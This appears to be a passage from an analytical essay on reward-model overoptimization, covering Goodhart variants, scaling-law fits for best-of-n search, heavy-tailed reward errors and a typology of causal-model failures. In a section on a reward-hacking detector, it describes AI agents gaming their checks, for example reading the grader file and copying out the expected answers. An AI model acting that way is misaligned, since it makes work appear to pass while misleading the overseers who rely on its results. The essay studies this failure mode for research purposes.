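R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and α and β take different values for each method and proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new results.

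Both formulas imply that gold reward eventually drops below the baseline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If gold reward peaks at n = 150, it returns to the baseline at about n = 26 million under the formula. A search over 60,000 samples could reach that point only if the peak came at about n = 32 or earlier. For most proxies, then, a claim that gold reward falls below the baseline is likely to be an extrapolation from the formula. A fall from the peak is a much weaker finding than a fall below the baseline.

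### Reading the taxonomy into the coefficients

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law to interpret their coefficients. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would be a fixed fraction of the proxy score, as in the shrinkage formula. Because the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, they treat the difference between its slope and α as the size of the regressional effect.

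"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that the extremal effect accounts for most of β, the coefficient of the term that lowers true reward as optimization increases, because stronger optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The paper reports that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, and interprets this as the proxy becoming more robust.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal variant with answer length, which correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length needn't improve quality, and they expect the result to look like a regressional effect. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal under best-of-n, which only selects from existing answers. Gao and colleagues leave out the adversarial variant because they judged their models too weak for it.

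This interpretation is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. Gao and colleagues note that a falling gold score could mean either that the noise breaks their assumptions or that another effect is present. The faulty device shows how easily one could confuse the two. Its error is independent of true value throughout. Its best-of-n results at n = 100, 1,000 and 3,000 were 2.3, 1.4 and 0.9, and the formula R(d) = d(α − βd) with α = 3.4 and β = 1.15 comes within 0.1 of all three. Someone who attributed β to the extremal effect would infer that the effect was strong and predict about −1.1 at n = 100,000, but the actual value is 2.5.

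For reinforcement learning, the size of the regressional effect would also depend on the units. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies d by a constant, which shifts log d by a constant and moves part of β log d into α. The gap between α and the proxy's slope then changes by more than a rescaling. In the best-of-n formula, the split between α and β doesn't depend on units in this way, because α is the slope at the start of the search. But Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and a straight line fitted them poorly, so the slope they compare with α is only approximate.

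Their formula does lead to a test that they left for later work. Suppose developers train in k rounds, refit the proxy on fresh answers before each round, and cover an equal part of the distance d in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refitting adds βd log k and leaves α unchanged, as expected if β came from extrapolation and α from noise. The predicted peak is k times as high as with a single round and k times as far from the start. This gain can't keep growing with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. Matching the prediction for a few rounds would not prove their interpretation, because labelling fresh answers can also correct errors that were independent of true value.

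The set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want, such as when people reward the mere appearance of success.

### The tails of real reward models

If the proxies in that experiment had heavy-tailed errors, independent noise could explain the falling gold score. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that a chat model had written. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which settles at a stable value if the tail follows a power law.

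The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts, though with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimator didn't settle. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to interpret because one extreme value suggested a heavy tail, but the scores were also consistent with a light one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open-source reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, so its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially.

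Kwa and colleagues inferred from these measurements that error and value were probably dependent in the gold-model experiment, unless their search had missed a heavy tail or OpenAI's models had one that the open models lacked.

Each step of the argument has a weakness. The experiments measure the score U, not the error X. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that heavy tails in the error and the true value could cancel out. A sample of 16,000 gives almost no information about errors that occur once in a million texts. And a light tail guarantees only that true value ends up high, so it could still dip as optimization increases. Gui and colleagues show that true value cannot dip under best-of-n if the logarithm of the error's density curves downward everywhere, as a normal density's does. The roughly normal scores are consistent with this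 condition in the range that Kwa and colleagues sampled.

Gui and colleagues also suggest a more direct measurement for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. All wrong answers have the same true value, so their scores vary only because of error. Plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers above each score therefore shows the tail of the error. If the line bends steadily downward, the tail is lighter than exponential, and if it flattens out, the tail is heavy. The right answers can be used to check whether the error is independent of true value. If it is, their scores should have the same distribution as those of the wrong answers, shifted up by a constant. Both checks cover only the range of scores in the sample.

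### Peak reward and the amount of data

A recent variant of the gold-model experiment seems at first to support an account based on noise alone. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, as well as on the KL budget K. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the chooser knows only which answer was better in each of M pairs. They prove that the average gain over a random answer is at most

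σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normal quantity by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The chooser knows nothing about the others, so at best it can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws. If the chooser compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, the gain comes within a constant factor of the bound, even when some labels are wrong. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles using noisy preference data to choose among independent normal variables.

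They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance across proxies when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of them. The curve fit equally well when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same answers that imitates training with a KL penalty.

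The fit supports slow growth in M more strongly than the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variance and its square root explained 99.2%. Over this range the two functions, once rescaled, never differ by more than about 4% of their total rise. Tests on the larger proxies with exact labels favoured the square root. The fitted curve also leaves out p, which matters because a search of 8,192 answers uses about 8 nats. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, K would be the smaller term from about M = 1,500 onwards and gains would level off. They kept growing, so presumably only a small share of the comparisons is relevant to any one prompt.

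The fit can't show whether gold reward declined at large budgets, because the fitted quantity is the peak and anything after it doesn't affect R². The theory doesn't predict a decline either. Its ideal proxy is the average gold reward given the comparisons, and the expected gold reward of an answer chosen by that proxy equals its proxy score, however hard the search. Raising K beyond log(pM) would make gold reward plateau. Aouad and colleagues still warn that a larger budget risks over-optimization, because real proxies fall short of this ideal.

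Their results therefore support the view that limited information sets the height of the peak, but not the view that noise explains a fall after it. An extremal account also predicts that the peak grows with M, because extra comparisons would shrink the region in which a proxy has to extrapolate. The gold scores were not normally distributed, and were skewed towards low values in all four prompts the researchers examined.

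### Labels that have drifted

Researchers comparing results also have to check how each paper defines its labels. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, train a small model to spot cheating in records of AI agents at work on command-line tasks. They use Manheim and Garrabrant's four names because, they argue, each variant calls for a different remedy. But they define "regressional" as a correlation that holds on the training data and "degrades under optimization pressure". In their example, an agent is told to make code fast. Speed goes with good engineering under normal effort, but an agent that pushes hard for it writes code that nobody can maintain. By the original definitions, that is an extremal effect, since the relation breaks outside the data where it was observed.

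They define "extremal" by the shape of the curve, as the point beyond which more optimization makes the outcome worse. Heavy-tailed independent noise would satisfy this definition, although it is regressional in the original sense. This mistake matters in practice because someone who reads "regressional" in the original sense would discount the code's speed by a fixed factor and still pick the same unmaintainable program.

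Belenky and colleagues propose labelling every record with its variant, but a single record rarely contains enough information, because the variants are defined by how whole groups of options behave. For example, they label an agent's behaviour adversarial if it reads the file that checks its work and copies out the expected answers. Under the response test, the label depends on whether the agent would have done the same without expecting a check, and finding out requires a second run with a different rule.

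### Sorting by structure, function and randomness

Mateusz's 2025 typology sorts failures by which part of a causal model was wrong, without using the four names. In the model, the chooser's action affects the target, and the target affects the measure. An error of structure is a mistake about which variables influence which. Drugs aimed at amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease may rest on such an error, if the plaques are only a symptom. An error of function is a mistake about the form of an influence. For example, before Max Kleiber's measurements, biologists expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but the data suggested 3/4. An error of randomness is a mistake about the distribution of the random parts, such as planning for accidents as if their severity had a thin tail when it has a fat one.

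Cases can also be divided by when the model went wrong. It may have been wrong when the chooser learned it, become outdated since, or failed because of the chooser's action. An experimenter can often separate these cases by keeping a comparison group in which nobody selects. If the relation between the proxy and the goal changes there too, the selection didn't cause the change.

This scheme has one clear diagnostic advantage over the original four categories. It separates the faulty device, which it puts under randomness, from the change in regime, which it puts under function, even though their averages look the same. It is less helpful with ordinary noise. Mateusz treats the regressional effect as a direct link from the action to the measure that bypasses the target. This describes selection reasonably well, because choosing a different basketball player changes both the skill the coach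 gets and the amount by which height overstates it. But the post counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the chooser, on learning the outcome, would see that another action was better. When every option has the same normal noise, the highest scorer is still the best choice available. By that definition, a coach who picks the tallest player and is disappointed has made no error of structure, function or randomness, and so has not suffered a Goodhart failure.
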